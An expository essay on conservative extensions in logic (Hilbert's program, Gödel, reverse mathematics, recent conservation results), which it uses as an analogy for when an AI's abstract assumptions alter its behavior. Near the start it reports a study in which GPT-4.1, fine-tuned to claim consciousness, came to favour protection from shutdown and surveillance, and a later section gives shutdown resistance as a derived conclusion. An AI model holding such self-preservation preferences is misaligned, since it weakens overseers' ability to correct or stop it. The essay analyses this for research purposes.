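# When Differences in an AI's Abstract Assumptions Change Its Concrete Behavior

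## What a conservative extension is and why it bears on AI behavior

An artificial intelligence (AI) system that predicts or plans works from assumptions, some of which may be abstract, such as whether infinite sets exist, what consciousness is, or what makes one outcome better than another. Two systems can differ in these assumptions and still behave the same way. For example, two programs might check whether a railway's signals could ever let two trains onto the same stretch of track. One uses mathematics that includes infinite sets, and the other uses mathematics with only finite numbers. The layout has finitely many settings, so both programs can check all of them, and assuming infinite sets exist doesn't change the answer.

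Other differences in assumptions do change behavior. In *Consciousness Cluster*, researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1 (trained it further on chosen examples) to claim that it is conscious. The fine-tuned model then expressed preferences about other things. Roughly, it held that a model's thinking has value in itself, so people should protect it from shutdown, surveillance and manipulation. It still described itself as an AI when asked. Anyone who runs such a system and may need to switch it off has reason to care about that difference.

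Mathematical logic can precisely describe part of the difference between the two cases. A *conservative extension* of a theory adds assumptions to it without yielding new conclusions of some chosen kind. If one party holds an assumption that the other does without, and it is conservative over everything they both accept, the same conclusions of that kind follow for both. Logicians proved their results about lists of axioms, which most AI systems don't resemble, so applying the idea to AI is an analogy that holds only under certain conditions.

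### Theories, proofs and models

A formal theory begins with a *vocabulary*, the fixed list of terms in which its statements are written. For a small building the vocabulary might contain "room", "heater", "is in", "is on" and "is warm". Statements combine these terms with "and", "or", "not", "if", "for all" and "there exists". The *axioms* are the statements that the theory takes as given. Three will do for the building:

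1. Every room has at least one heater in it.
2. If some heater in a room is on, the room is warm.
3. If every heater in a room is off, the room is not warm.

A *proof* is a finite chain of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule of logic. For example, we can prove from these axioms that if all the heaters in the building are on, all the rooms are warm. Every room has a heater by the first axiom, and that heater is on, so the room is warm by the second axiom. The *theory* is the axioms and everything provable from them.

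A *model* of a theory is a situation in which all the axioms hold. For example, a building with one cold room and one heater, switched off, is a model of these three axioms. In ordinary first-order logic, a statement is provable from the axioms exactly when it is true in every model of them, so a single model in which it fails shows that it cannot be proved. The building's only room is cold, so the axioms do not prove "every room is warm".

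Arithmetic works in the same way on a larger scale. *A Reverse Mathematical Analysis of Hilbert's Nullstellensatz and Basis Theorem* (Kulshreshtha, 2024) sets out the usual language of arithmetic, whose terms are built from 0, 1, variables, addition and multiplication, along with axioms as simple as m + 0 = m. Such a theory can also describe computers, because numbers can encode other things. The formula (m + n)² + m turns any pair of numbers into a single number from which the pair can be recovered. *From foundations to applications* (Eastaugh, 2026) uses this pairing to build integers, fractions and real numbers. Repeated pairing can also encode the successive states of a running program, so that a claim about what the program does becomes a claim about numbers.

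### Adding a hidden property

We can add the term "primed" to the building's vocabulary to name a property of heaters that no instrument detects. One party assumes that every heater is primed and another assumes that none is, so they cannot both be right if the building has at least one heater.

Neither assumption changes any conclusion about rooms, heaters or warmth. Suppose a building satisfies the three original axioms, and we label all its heaters "primed". The labeling leaves the original facts unchanged, and the building now satisfies the first party's extra axiom too. So if a statement in the old vocabulary is false in some building that satisfies the original axioms, it is still false there after the labeling, and the larger theory cannot prove it. The same argument works for the second party if we label no heaters.

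The general definition has two forms. Let B be the *base theory*, the axioms that both parties accept. Let T be a theory that contains B and adds something, and let Γ be a class of statements in B's vocabulary. In the deductive form, T is conservative over B for Γ when

for every statement φ in Γ, if T ⊢ φ then B ⊢ φ,

where ⊢ means "proves". T has no new theorems in the class. In the model form, one can expand every model of B into a model of T, which means keeping its objects and all the old facts and deciding only how the new terms apply.

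The model form implies the deductive form, by the labeling argument. If B does not prove φ, then φ is false in some model of B. By the model form, that model can be expanded into a model of T. Since φ contains no new terms, it is still false in the expanded model, so T does not prove φ either. *Inseparability and Conservative Extensions of Description Logic Ontologies* (Botoeva, Konev and colleagues, 2018) surveys the rule-based descriptions of a subject that computers reason with. It uses this argument to show that adding a newly defined term is always conservative, because the new name can cover exactly the things its definition picks out while the rest of the model stays the same.

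Two assumptions about a hidden property can each be conservative alone but have new observable consequences together. Suppose a third party assumes that every primed heater is on and that every room has a primed heater. The first is conservative because we can label no heater primed, and the second because we can label them all primed. Together they imply that every room has a heater that is on, and so that every room is warm. The building with the cold room obeys the old axioms, but no labeling of its one heater satisfies both new ones. A temperature reading could therefore prove the third party wrong, even though checking each assumption separately would have found no problem.

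The deductive form does not imply the model form, because the deductive form depends on what the statements in the class Γ can express. Suppose the base has a single axiom, that every room has a heater, and we add the assumption that every room has one heater that is primed and another that is not. A room with only one heater cannot satisfy this assumption, however the heater is labeled, so the model form fails. Botoeva and colleagues work through a similar example. In ALC, one of the standard logics for such rule sets, no statement can distinguish one heater from two, so the addition proves nothing new. If Γ includes statements that count, "every room has at least two heaters" is a new theorem. An assumption can therefore look harmless only because whoever judged it chose a Γ that cannot express its effects.

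### Which statements about a machine are concrete

The natural class for judging behavior is *concrete statements*, such as those about what a program outputs or whether a machine ever enters a given state. These statements differ a good deal in how much they claim. Logicians sort them by their use of "for all" and "there exists", and Eastaugh gives the standard definitions. The lowest class contains statements in which every search through the numbers has a stated limit. These are *checkable*, meaning a finite calculation settles them. Statements in the next classes begin with one or two unlimited searches.

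| Class | Form | Example | What running the machine can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable | every search has a limit | it outputs 7 within a million steps | that the claim is true, or that it is false |
| Σ1 | some number has a checkable property | it halts | only that the claim is true |
| Π1 | every number has a checkable property | it never enters the bad state | only that the claim is false |
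| Π2 | for every number there is another that fits it | it halts on every input | neither |

"It halts" is Σ1 because it means that there is a number s such that the machine has stopped by step s. "It halts on every input" is Π2 because it means that there is such a step for every input. We can confirm that a machine halts by watching it stop, but if it is still running after a billion steps, we don't know for certain whether it will stop at the next one. Watching can neither prove nor disprove the Π2 claim, because there are always more inputs to try and a run that has not stopped may still do so.

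How much an added assumption can matter depends on the class of statement. If the base can carry out elementary arithmetic, it already settles every statement that a finite computation can check, such as what a machine does in its first million steps, because the record of those steps amounts to a proof. A stronger theory could differ on these statements only by contradicting the base. If a machine halts, the record of its run likewise proves in the base that it halts, so an extension that proves "it halts" when the base cannot is wrong about the machine. But no finite record covers "it never enters the bad state". A stronger theory can prove true statements of this form that the base cannot, and many of the things people want to know about a machine's safety have this form.

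A physical computer has finite memory, so in principle even a claim that it will "never" do something can be checked in a finite number of steps, as with the railway signals. But any machine of interest has far too many possible states to check one by one, so the unlimited statements are still the useful ones to reason about.

### Hilbert's program

Conservativeness first became a goal in a dispute about infinity. In the 1920s the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer and others rejected arguments that treat infinite totalities as given. The German mathematician David Hilbert wanted to keep such arguments and show that they were safe.

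Hilbert (1925), in *On the Infinite*, used an example to separate the unproblematic, "finitary" part of mathematics from the rest. Let p be the largest prime then known, a number of 39 digits. Euclid's argument shows that there is a prime between p + 1 and p! + 1, where p! is the product of all the whole numbers up to p. Here "there is" only abbreviates a very long but finite list: p + 1 is prime, or p + 2 is, and so on up to p! + 1. Without the upper limit, the claim is only that there is a prime greater than p. This claim is weaker, yet Hilbert regarded the step to it as a leap into the transfinite, because it no longer abbreviates a finite list. He called directly verifiable statements *real*. To reason about the others with ordinary logic, he proposed treating them as *ideal* statements, which are added to keep the rules simple, much as the imaginary number i keeps the laws about roots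 of equations simple.

In *The Foundations of Mathematics*, Hilbert (1927) required that whatever the additions imply about the old objects already be valid in the old domain. At first he planned to secure this with a consistency proof. The logician Stephen Simpson, in *Hilbert's Statement of His Program*, lays out the plan in three steps: isolate finitary mathematics, rebuild the rest as one large formal system, and prove by finitary means that the system is consistent. Every Π1 statement provable in the large system would then be true by finitary standards.

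Hilbert argued for that last step using Fermat's claim that aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ has no solution in positive whole numbers when p is greater than 2. Suppose someone proves the claim with ideal methods, and someone else finds four numbers that violate it. Calculating both sides of the equation would prove them equal, while the ideal proof implies that they are not. The system would then contain a contradiction, which the consistency proof has ruled out. The same reasoning applies to a machine. If a consistent theory with enough arithmetic proves that the machine never enters the bad state, then it never does, because a record of the machine entering that state would contradict the theorem.

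The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert's Program* recounts that the program's aim shifted from consistency to conservativeness in the second half of the 1920s. The shift may have been partly prompted by the mathematician Hermann Weyl, who in 1925 compared Hilbert's mathematics with theoretical physics. Weyl observed that physicists test a system as a whole against experience, rather than testing each sentence about unseen things separately. Hilbert made a similar comparison in the 1927 lecture, saying that experiment can check only some consequences of physical laws, just as only the real statements of mathematics can be verified directly. In this comparison, finitary statements correspond to observation sentences, which report what an experimenter sees. When the question is how an AI system behaves, concrete statements play that role.

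In 1930 Kurt Gödel announced two theorems that, on the usual view, ended Hilbert's program in its original form. The first is that any consistent formal theory with enough arithmetic leaves some true Π1 statement unproved. Craig Smoryński argued in 1977 that this is enough to rule out conservativeness, because a theory strong enough for all of mathematics proves a statement of this kind that its finitary part can't prove. The second theorem is that no such theory proves its own consistency. So there can be no finitary proof that the large system is consistent, provided that the system can express every finitary method.

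The philosopher Michael Detlefsen has defended Hilbert against Smoryński's argument. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes his view, ideal mathematics need only avoid conflict with real mathematics, and it may prove real statements that finitary methods cannot. Whether or not this is the right reading of Hilbert, an assumption that is not conservative isn't necessarily mistaken, because the concrete conclusions it adds may all be true.

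Gödel ruled out a single guarantee for the whole of mathematics, but particular theories can still be conservative over weaker ones. Eastaugh describes a case in which adding an axiom about infinite objects yields no new theorems of pure arithmetic.

### When rival assumptions agree

The disputes that matter for AI usually have two sides, each with its own assumption. Two theories T₁ and T₂ are *rival extensions* of B if they add conflicting assumptions to it, such as that every heater is primed and that none is. If both are conservative over B for the class Γ, they prove exactly the same statements in Γ. Any statement φ in Γ that T₁ proves is also provable in B, because T₁ is conservative, and therefore in T₂, because T₂ contains B. The same argument works with T₁ and T₂ swapped.

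If two theories share a base and one proves a concrete statement that the other does not, then at least one of the assumptions added to the base is not conservative for such statements.

Conservativity has three limits. First, it covers only the chosen class of statements, so two theories that agree on every Π1 statement may still disagree on a Π2 one. Second, it covers only the assumptions being compared. As the example of the third party's heaters showed, adding another assumption can make a harmless one lead to a prediction. Third, it covers only what the theories prove. If the base theory doesn't settle a concrete question, neither rival does, but a system that has to act will have to guess, and the disputed assumption may well influence its guess.

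AI systems must meet further conditions. They need a shared base and a shared vocabulary for their predictions. Each system must also reach its concrete conclusions by something close to deduction from its assumptions, and choose its actions by those conclusions alone. A planner that works from written rules may come close to this, but GPT-4.1 probably does not. "I am conscious" logically implies nothing about shutdown without further premises, such as that conscious beings have a claim to go on existing. One explanation in *Consciousness Cluster* is that a model which claims to be conscious behaves more like a human, and humans value survival, privacy and autonomy. If so, the link came from association rather than proof, and a theorem about proofs could not have been used to predict it.

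Someone who wants to know whether a given difference in assumptions will show in behavior therefore has a series of questions to ask:

1. Does the disputed assumption add any concrete conclusions to what both parties already accept?
2. If it adds none, does it make the same conclusions cheaper to reach? A system with an hour to decide can act only on what it works out within the hour.
3. Does the system trust what its theory proves? Proving a statement and relying on it can come apart.
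4. Do the system's goals, or its rule for making decisions, depend on the disputed matter? Two systems with identical predictions may still want different things.
5. If their values do differ, how much is lost, by one party's measure, when the other party's system does the choosing?
6. Where the system's picture of the world consists of explicit rules, can an auditor compute the effect of a change?
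7. Where a neural network has learned that picture from data, what can take the place of such a computation?
8. When researchers alter what a language model appears to believe, how much of what it does changes along with it?

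## Testing whether an assumption adds concrete conclusions

To test whether a disputed assumption adds concrete conclusions, logicians first fix a base theory and a class of statements that matter. They then look for either a statement in that class that follows from the base theory only when the assumption is added, or a proof that no such statement exists, in which case the assumption is called conservative over the base theory for that class.

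Both parties must accept the base theory, or one of them can reject the result. *Computational reverse mathematics and foundational analysis* (Eastaugh 2018) gives the example of two colleagues, Sarah and Rebecca. Sarah accepts a set of numbers only if it can be defined by referring to numbers alone. Rebecca also accepts Π¹₁ comprehension, an axiom scheme whose definitions may refer to all sets of numbers at once. Rebecca shows that an ordinary theorem of algebra, which Sarah is inclined to believe, implies Π¹₁ comprehension. This is awkward for Sarah because the proof uses only a weak base theory that she also accepts. She could have ignored a proof that relied on stronger axioms.

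In the third step, a single new theorem shows that an assumption is not conservative, but proving that it is conservative means showing that for each proof of a concrete statement in the larger theory, there is a proof of that statement in the base. This is a Π2 statement, so checking proofs one at a time can never confirm it. Software can decide the question for some restricted rule languages. There is no general method for theories that contain arithmetic, and logicians usually have to construct models.

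Calling a theorem "new" also assumes that the base theory is consistent, since an inconsistent theory already proves everything. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. As Eastaugh points out, Sarah's axioms therefore cannot prove that Rebecca's yield any new theorems.

### Where sound theories first differ

Very little arithmetic is enough to prove every true Σ1 statement. Robinson arithmetic has eight axioms and no principle of induction. Writing S(y) for the number after y, two of the axioms are x + 0 = x and x + S(y) = S(x + y). They are enough to work out any particular sum:

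2 + 2 = S(2 + 1) = S(S(2 + 0)) = S(S(2)) = 4.

Two similar axioms do the same for products, and other axioms imply that different numerals name different numbers. A search with a stated limit reduces to a finite list of cases. For example, "some number below 3 has the property" becomes "0 has it, or 1 has it, or 2 has it". So Robinson arithmetic proves every true checkable statement and disproves every false one. If a Σ1 statement is true, some number n has the checkable property. Robinson arithmetic proves that n has it, and therefore that some number has it.

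A theory is *sound* if everything it proves about numbers is true. Any two sound theories that contain Robinson arithmetic prove the same Σ1 statements, namely the true ones. They can first differ on Π1 statements, such as "this machine never enters the bad state".

A consistent theory can still prove false statements. If Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the natural numbers, is consistent, then by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it stays consistent when we add the axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". The new theory proves the false Σ1 statement that a program searching for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic will eventually find one. A system that acted on this theory might wait forever for the program to stop.

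A counterexample to a Π1 theorem would contradict the theory that proved it, as in Hilbert's argument about Fermat's claim. So if one consistent theory with this much arithmetic proves a Π1 claim and another disproves it, the claim is true.

### Adding definable sets to arithmetic

The first full proof concerns a mild assumption about infinite objects. Peano arithmetic (PA) consists of the basic axioms for addition and multiplication together with induction. For every formula φ in the language of arithmetic, if φ(0) holds, and φ(n) always implies φ(n + 1), then φ holds of every number. The theory ACA₀, named after its "arithmetical comprehension axiom", adds variables for sets of numbers and two principles about them:

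1. *Comprehension.* For every arithmetical formula φ(n), there is a set that contains exactly the numbers n for which φ(n) holds. The formula may mention particular sets, but it may not say "for every set" or "there is a set".
2. *Set induction.* If a set contains 0, and contains n + 1 whenever it contains n, then it contains every number.

ACA₀ proves everything that PA proves, because comprehension turns any formula of arithmetic into a set, to which set induction applies. We want to show that ACA₀ proves nothing more about numbers.

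Let M be any model of PA. M may contain "numbers" beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on, because the axioms do not exclude them, but the argument works either way. Let the sets be all the collections of M's numbers that can be defined by a formula of arithmetic, where the formula may refer to particular members of M. The numbers are unchanged, so the basic axioms still hold.

Set induction holds because each set X has a defining formula ψ. If X contains 0 and is closed under adding 1, then ψ(0) holds and ψ(n) always implies ψ(n + 1). Induction in PA then shows that ψ holds for every number in M, so X contains them all.

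For comprehension, suppose φ(n) refers to the sets A and B, defined by the formulas α and β. We can replace every "t is in A" with α(t) and every "t is in B" with β(t). Since φ doesn't contain "for every set" or "there is a set", this removes every reference to a set. The result is a formula of arithmetic, so the collection it defines is already among our sets.

We have therefore expanded M into a model of ACA₀ without changing any fact about its numbers. So, as with the primed heaters, ACA₀ proves nothing new in the old vocabulary. It is conservative over PA for all *arithmetical* statements, meaning those whose searches all run over numbers, however many searches there are.

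The restriction on comprehension is essential. Second-order arithmetic, or Z₂, also allows comprehension for formulas containing "for every set". The proof fails for Z₂ because we cannot remove that phrase by substituting a definition. The theorem fails too, because Z₂ proves that PA is consistent, which is a Π1 statement that PA cannot prove.

### Choice and the size of the continuum

The second proof concerns the *axiom of choice* and the *generalized continuum hypothesis*, two of the best-known disputed assumptions in mathematics. The axiom of choice is the assumption that for any collection of nonempty sets, some function picks one member from each. The generalized continuum hypothesis is the assumption that for any infinite set, no set is larger than it but smaller than the collection of all its subsets. The plain continuum hypothesis is the same assumption for the set of natural numbers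 only. The base is ZF (Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory without choice), which is strong enough for most of mathematics.

The axiom of choice uses the same vocabulary as ZF, and if ZF is consistent, it does not prove choice. So adding choice to ZF yields new theorems about sets. But it yields no new theorems about the natural numbers, and the proof of this shrinks the universe of sets instead of adding labels to it.

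Gödel built a universe, L, in stages. He started with nothing. At each stage, he added every set that some formula defines from the sets already present. At limit stages, he collected everything so far, and he continued through all the infinite stages. He proved within ZF that all the axioms of ZF still hold if we read "set" as "set in L".

Choice holds in L because we can order its members so that every nonempty set has a first one, which a function can then choose. Each set first appears at some stage, defined by a formula that refers to sets from earlier stages. We order the sets by stage, then by formula, then by the earlier sets that the formula mentions. The generalized continuum hypothesis holds because all the subsets in L of an infinite set of size κ appear before stage κ⁺, where κ⁺ is the next size up. Only κ⁺ sets appear before that stage, so no size lies between κ and the number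 of subsets.

Now suppose that ZF with both assumptions proves an arithmetical statement σ. The proof uses finitely many axioms, and ZF proves that each of them holds in L. The rules of logic also work inside L, so ZF proves that σ holds in L. L has the same natural numbers as the full universe, with the same addition and multiplication, because each number appears at a finite stage and the set of all of them appears soon after the first infinite stage. Since σ is only about these numbers, ZF proves that σ holds in L if and only if σ holds. So ZF proves σ without either assumption.

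In 1963 Paul Cohen invented *forcing*, a way of adding sets to a model of set theory, and used it to make the continuum hypothesis fail. Forcing adds no natural numbers, so denying the hypothesis yields no new arithmetical theorems either. If one system accepts ZFC (ZF with choice) and the continuum hypothesis, and another accepts ZFC and the hypothesis's negation, the two contradict each other but prove exactly the same statements about what any program does.

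### Weaker bases and finer classes

Much of the research on conservation uses weaker bases, partly because they tie the conclusions more closely to computation. The usual choice is RCA₀, which guarantees only the sets that a program can compute from sets already given and allows induction only for Σ1 formulas. Primitive recursive arithmetic, or PRA, is weaker still. It describes functions that a program can compute with loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start.

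*Weak König's lemma* states that every infinite tree of yes-or-no choices has an infinite path. Adding this lemma to RCA₀ gives the theory WKL₀. As Eastaugh explains, the lemma goes beyond what computation provides, because a program can compute some infinite trees for which no program can compute an infinite path. Yet WKL₀ and RCA₀ prove the same arithmetical statements.

The logician Leo Harrington proved the stronger result that WKL₀ is conservative over RCA₀ for Π¹₁ statements. These have the form "every set X of numbers has the property θ", where θ refers only to numbers and to X. They are different from the much simpler Π1 statements. Suppose that RCA₀ does not prove some Π¹₁ statement. Then RCA₀ has a countable model containing a set Z that lacks the property. Harrington showed how to add sets to this model, without changing its numbers, until weak König's lemma holds. Z still lacks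 the property in the larger model, because whether Z has it depends only on Z and the numbers. So WKL₀ does not prove the statement either. This method does not work for Σ¹₁ statements, which have the form "some set has the property", because one of the added sets might have it.

Harvey Friedman proved that WKL₀ is also conservative over PRA for Π2 statements. Eastaugh describes Wilfried Sieg's procedure for turning any WKL₀ proof of such a statement into a PRA proof. Someone who doubts WKL₀ can therefore convert a proof and check the result, although the philosopher John Burgess has objected that this does not justify trusting WKL₀ as a whole.

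The strength of *Ramsey's theorem for pairs* took far longer to determine. The theorem states that if we color every pair of natural numbers red or blue, there is an infinite set of numbers whose pairs all have the same color. It implies a collection principle, roughly that a finite union of finite sets is finite, which RCA₀ does not prove in full, so the theorem does add arithmetical conclusions to RCA₀. In *The proof-theoretic strength of Ramsey's theorem for pairs and two colors*, Patey and Yokoyama (2016) showed that it adds no Π3 conclusions. Π3 statements place a third unlimited search after the two in a Π2 statement. The result still holds when weak König's lemma is included, so RCA₀ with both principles proves no Π2 statement that PRA cannot.

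That result applies to proofs that programs terminate, because "this program halts on every input" is a Π2 statement. Patey and Yokoyama note that several tools for proving termination rely on a method based on Ramsey's theorem for pairs. Someone who doubts the theorem because it asserts that certain infinite sets exist can still accept every termination claim it proves over RCA₀.

Ramsey's theorem adds even less if the base already includes the collection principle. In *Π⁰₄ conservation of Ramsey's theorem for pairs*, Le Houérou, Levy Patey and Yokoyama (2023) showed that it adds no new conclusions up to Π4 over this base. They described the extension to all Π¹₁ statements as arguably the area's most important open question. Hank Hwang has since proved it, according to Patey (2026) in *The first-order part of the Ordered Variable Word theorem*. Patey proves the same for a related theorem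 about coloring strings of letters.

In August 2026, a much bolder assumption, *Lévy–Montague reflection*, turned out to be conservative. It states that for any given formula, every set belongs to some countable collection of sets in which the formula is true of exactly the same things as in the whole universe. It differs from the assumption that whatever a theory proves is true, which is also called reflection. Pakhomov (2026), in *Lévy–Montague reflection is Π¹₁-conservative over WKL₀*, proved that WKL₀ with Lévy–Montague reflection is conservative over RCA₀ for Π¹₁ statements and over PRA for Π2 statements.

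Pakhomov also showed exactly where conservation stops. In the smallest model of RCA₀, every set has a number, that of a program that computes it. Reflection rules this out:

1. Suppose that some formula gives every set a number. Reflection supplies a countable collection Y that agrees with the whole universe about which numbers name a set, and about which sets they name.
2. List the members of Y, and let D contain the number z exactly when the z-th member does not contain z. D differs from every member of Y, so it is not in Y.
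3. But D has a number, e. Since e names a set in the universe, it also names one in Y, and that set must be D. This is a contradiction.

So reflection proves that some set is not in the numbering. This is a Σ¹₁ statement that RCA₀ does not prove, but the difference does not change any conclusion about what a program does.

| Added assumption or theory | Base | Class with no new theorems | Proved by |
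|---|---|---|---|
| ACA₀ | PA | arithmetical | the definable-sets argument |
| choice and the generalized continuum hypothesis | ZF | arithmetical | Gödel |
| the continuum hypothesis or its negation | ZFC | arithmetical | Gödel and Cohen |
| WKL₀ | RCA₀ | Π¹₁ | Harrington |
| WKL₀ | PRA | Π2 | Friedman |
| WKL₀ and Ramsey's theorem for pairs | RCA₀ | Π3 | Patey and Yokoyama |
| Ramsey's theorem for pairs | RCA₀ and collection | Π¹₁ | Hwang, as reported by Patey |
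| WKL₀ and Lévy–Montague reflection | RCA₀ | Π¹₁, but not Σ¹₁ | Pakhomov |
| WKL₀ and Lévy–Montague reflection | PRA | Π2 | Pakhomov |

The entries in this table are hard to guess. Pakhomov had not expected reflection to be conservative, and reached the result through a long exchange with Anthropic's language model Fable 5. The known proof assumes that Z₂ proves no false Σ1 statement, so someone who accepts only RCA₀ cannot yet verify that adding reflection is harmless.

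### Assumptions that do add conclusions

Some assumptions about infinite sets have consequences for programs. An *inaccessible cardinal* is an uncountable size κ that we cannot reach by taking all the subsets of a smaller set or by combining fewer than κ smaller sets. The sets built before stage κ of the universe of sets satisfy every axiom of ZFC, so they form a model of ZFC. A theory with a model is consistent, so ZFC with an inaccessible cardinal proves that ZFC is consistent. ZFC alone cannot prove this unless it is inconsistent.

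The new theorem is Π1. It is equivalent to the claim that a certain program, which lists the consequences of ZFC and stops if it finds a contradiction, will run forever. Someone who accepts the inaccessible cardinal can deduce this, but someone who accepts only ZFC cannot.

By contrast, denying that inaccessible cardinals exist adds no conclusions about arithmetic. If a model of ZFC contains an inaccessible cardinal, cutting the model off at the smallest one leaves a model of ZFC that has the same natural numbers and no inaccessible cardinals. So only the side that affirms inaccessible cardinals draws extra conclusions about programs.

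Whether a new term adds conclusions sometimes depends on how a system reasons with it. Suppose we add the word "true" to PA, with rules for sentences of arithmetic: an equation is true if its two sides are equal, "A and B" is true if both parts are, "for every x, A(x)" is true if every instance is, and so on. If induction still applies only to formulas in the old vocabulary, this adds no new theorems about numbers. The deductive form of conservativeness therefore holds, but the model form fails because some models of PA can't be given an assignment of "true" that obeys the rules.

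If "true" may also appear in induction, we can prove that all the axioms of PA are true and that each step of a proof leads from truths to truths. By induction on the number of steps, every theorem of PA is true. "0 = 1" is not true, so PA does not prove it, and PA is consistent. This consistency statement is a new Π1 theorem, even though the rules for "true" are the same as before. An AI system will probably reason with a new concept as it does with any other, so an auditor should test the concept together with the general methods of reasoning that the system will apply to it.

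*Two-sorted Frege arithmetic* shows how easy it is to overlook such an effect. It starts from Hume's principle, which states that the number of Fs equals the number of Gs exactly when the Fs and Gs can pair off one to one. If numbers are objects like any others, this principle implies that there are infinitely many objects, which pure logic does not prove. The philosopher Richard Kimberly Heck's version puts numbers in a separate category. It still proves that there are infinitely many numbers, but this seems irrelevant to the original objects. The literature contained a claim that the theory was conservative over pure second-order logic.

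The claim is false. Suppose there are infinitely many original objects. Even without Hume's principle, finite collections of them can stand in for numbers. Collections of equal size represent the same number, and joining two separate collections represents addition. The old language can therefore express "PA is consistent" as a statement about the original objects, but the old theory cannot prove it. Once the separate numbers are added, the logic also allows sets of those numbers. This gives the full strength of second-order arithmetic, which proves the statement. Since the argument assumed infinitely many original objects, the new theorem in pure logic is the translated form of "if there are infinitely many objects, then PA is consistent".

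The separate category did not prevent this, because the general principles for forming sets and relations applied to the new objects as well as the old ones.

### Combining harmless assumptions

The primed heaters example showed that two assumptions can be conservative separately but not together, and this pattern is general. Let A be a new statement whose truth the base does not constrain, and let c be a concrete statement that the base does not prove. Adding only A is conservative, because we can take any model of the base and count A as true. Adding only "if A then c" is also conservative, because we can count A as false, but adding both lets us prove c.

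For instance, A might be "this system is conscious" and c "this system will resist being shut down". If the base leaves open what consciousness is, neither A nor "if this system is conscious, it will resist being shut down" yields a prediction by itself, but a system that holds both will conclude that it will resist. Checking assumptions in pairs is not enough either. No two of A, B and "if A and B, then c" add a concrete conclusion, but all three together prove c.

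The danger disappears under two conditions. First, the two assumptions must not share any of the new terms they introduce. Second, each assumption must be conservative over the base for every statement in the base's vocabulary, not only the concrete ones. The proof uses Craig's interpolation theorem for first-order logic. By this theorem, if φ implies ψ, there is a statement θ such that φ implies θ, θ implies ψ, and θ uses only terms that appear in both φ and ψ.

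Suppose T₁ and T₂ are extensions of the base B that meet these conditions, and that together they prove a statement c in B's vocabulary.

1. The proof uses finitely many axioms. Let α₁ join those that come from T₁, and let α₂ join those from T₂. Then α₁ implies "if α₂ then c".
2. By interpolation, there is a θ such that α₁ implies θ, and θ implies "if α₂ then c". The two sides share only terms from B, so θ is in B's vocabulary.
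3. T₁ proves θ and is conservative over B, so B proves θ.
4. T₂ proves "if θ then c", because α₂ and θ together imply c. This statement is also in B's vocabulary, and T₂ is conservative, so B proves "if θ then c".
5. B therefore proves c.

In the example about consciousness, both assumptions use the new term "conscious", so the first condition fails. The argument also covers only the axioms the two theories already have. If the combined system applies induction to formulas that mix the two new vocabularies, it gains axioms that neither theory had, as happened with the word "true".

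The second condition matters because θ need not be concrete. Let ZFC be the base and arithmetical statements the class. The continuum hypothesis and its negation are both conservative. The negation implies "if the continuum hypothesis holds, then ZFC is consistent", so this conditional is conservative too. But the continuum hypothesis and the conditional together prove that ZFC is consistent. Neither assumption introduces a new term, so their new vocabularies don't overlap and the first condition holds trivially.

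A less contrived case starts from RCA₀ with all of PA's induction. Arithmetical comprehension adds no arithmetical theorems to this base, since the result is ACA₀. Lévy–Montague reflection adds none either, because Pakhomov's method of extending models leaves their numbers unchanged. But Pakhomov also notes that over ACA₀, even the simplest instances of reflection are equivalent to Π¹₁ comprehension, the scheme that Sarah rejects. That scheme proves that PA is consistent. So two respectable principles about sets, neither of which adds arithmetical theorems to the base on its own, together prove a new Π1 theorem.

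Some theorems also guarantee that additions of a restricted kind can be combined safely. One, from earlier work by Patey and Yokoyama, applies when the base and both additions consist of statements of the form "for every set X there is a set Y such that", followed by a limited amount of arithmetic about X and Y. If each addition is conservative for a matching class of statements, so are the two together. Le Houérou and colleagues apply this to Ramsey's theorem for pairs, which splits into two simpler principles of this form. One was already known to be conservative, so they only had to prove that the other was too. Patey and Yokoyama's theorem does not cover Lévy–Montague reflection, whose instances can contain further quantifiers over sets.

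### Whether doubt about choice should spread

Levy (2022), in *The price of mathematical scepticism*, argues that someone who doubts the axiom of choice, or doubts that the continuum hypothesis is definitely true or false, should also doubt that Z₃ is consistent. Z₃ is third-order arithmetic, which adds sets of sets of numbers, and ZF contains it. "Z₃ is consistent" is a Π1 statement. If Levy is right, a disagreement about choice or the continuum hypothesis may be a sign of a disagreement about the consistency of Z₃, which affects concrete conclusions even though the first disagreement does not.

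The argument begins from the strict view that we should doubt any statement until a proof or a reliable intuition supports it, and that long experience does not count as support. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. People had verified it up to about 4 × 10¹⁸, but Levy holds that this does not justify believing it even for the next even number. By the same standard, decades of work without finding a contradiction do not justify believing that a theory is consistent.

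The remaining grounds for believing that Z₃ is consistent are proof and intuition. The intuition behind Z₃ is that a function consists of independent, arbitrary choices, one for each input. According to Levy, this intuition supports three beliefs: that choice is true, that questions about sets of sets of numbers have definite answers, and that Z₃ is consistent because its axioms describe something real. We cannot accept only part of the intuition, so someone who rejects choice gives up the intuitive grounds for believing that Z₃ is consistent. Formal consistency proofs do not help, because the known ones use definitions that refer to all sets of sets of numbers, and someone who rejects the intuition has no reason to accept those definitions.

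This is consistent with the conservation theorem, which compares two parties who both keep ZF. Levy argues that one of them is no longer justified in keeping it. Levy does not claim that adding choice risks a contradiction, since Gödel's construction shows that if ZF with choice were inconsistent, ZF without it would be too. Levy uses "doubt" to mean a lack of belief, so the skeptic should not conclude that Z₃ is inconsistent.

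The weakest premise excludes experience as evidence. Levy acknowledges that mathematicians rely on experience when they trust a proof that a computer or another person has checked, but sets such cases aside. If a long record without contradictions is any evidence of consistency, it is evidence for people who doubt choice as much as for people who accept it, so their disagreement about choice need not lead them to disagree about consistency. How much such a record should count is open to question. Levy cites a reply by the logician Joel David Hamkins that many clever people tried for centuries to refute the negation of Fermat's Last Theorem and failed, yet it turned out to be inconsistent with the rest of mathematics.

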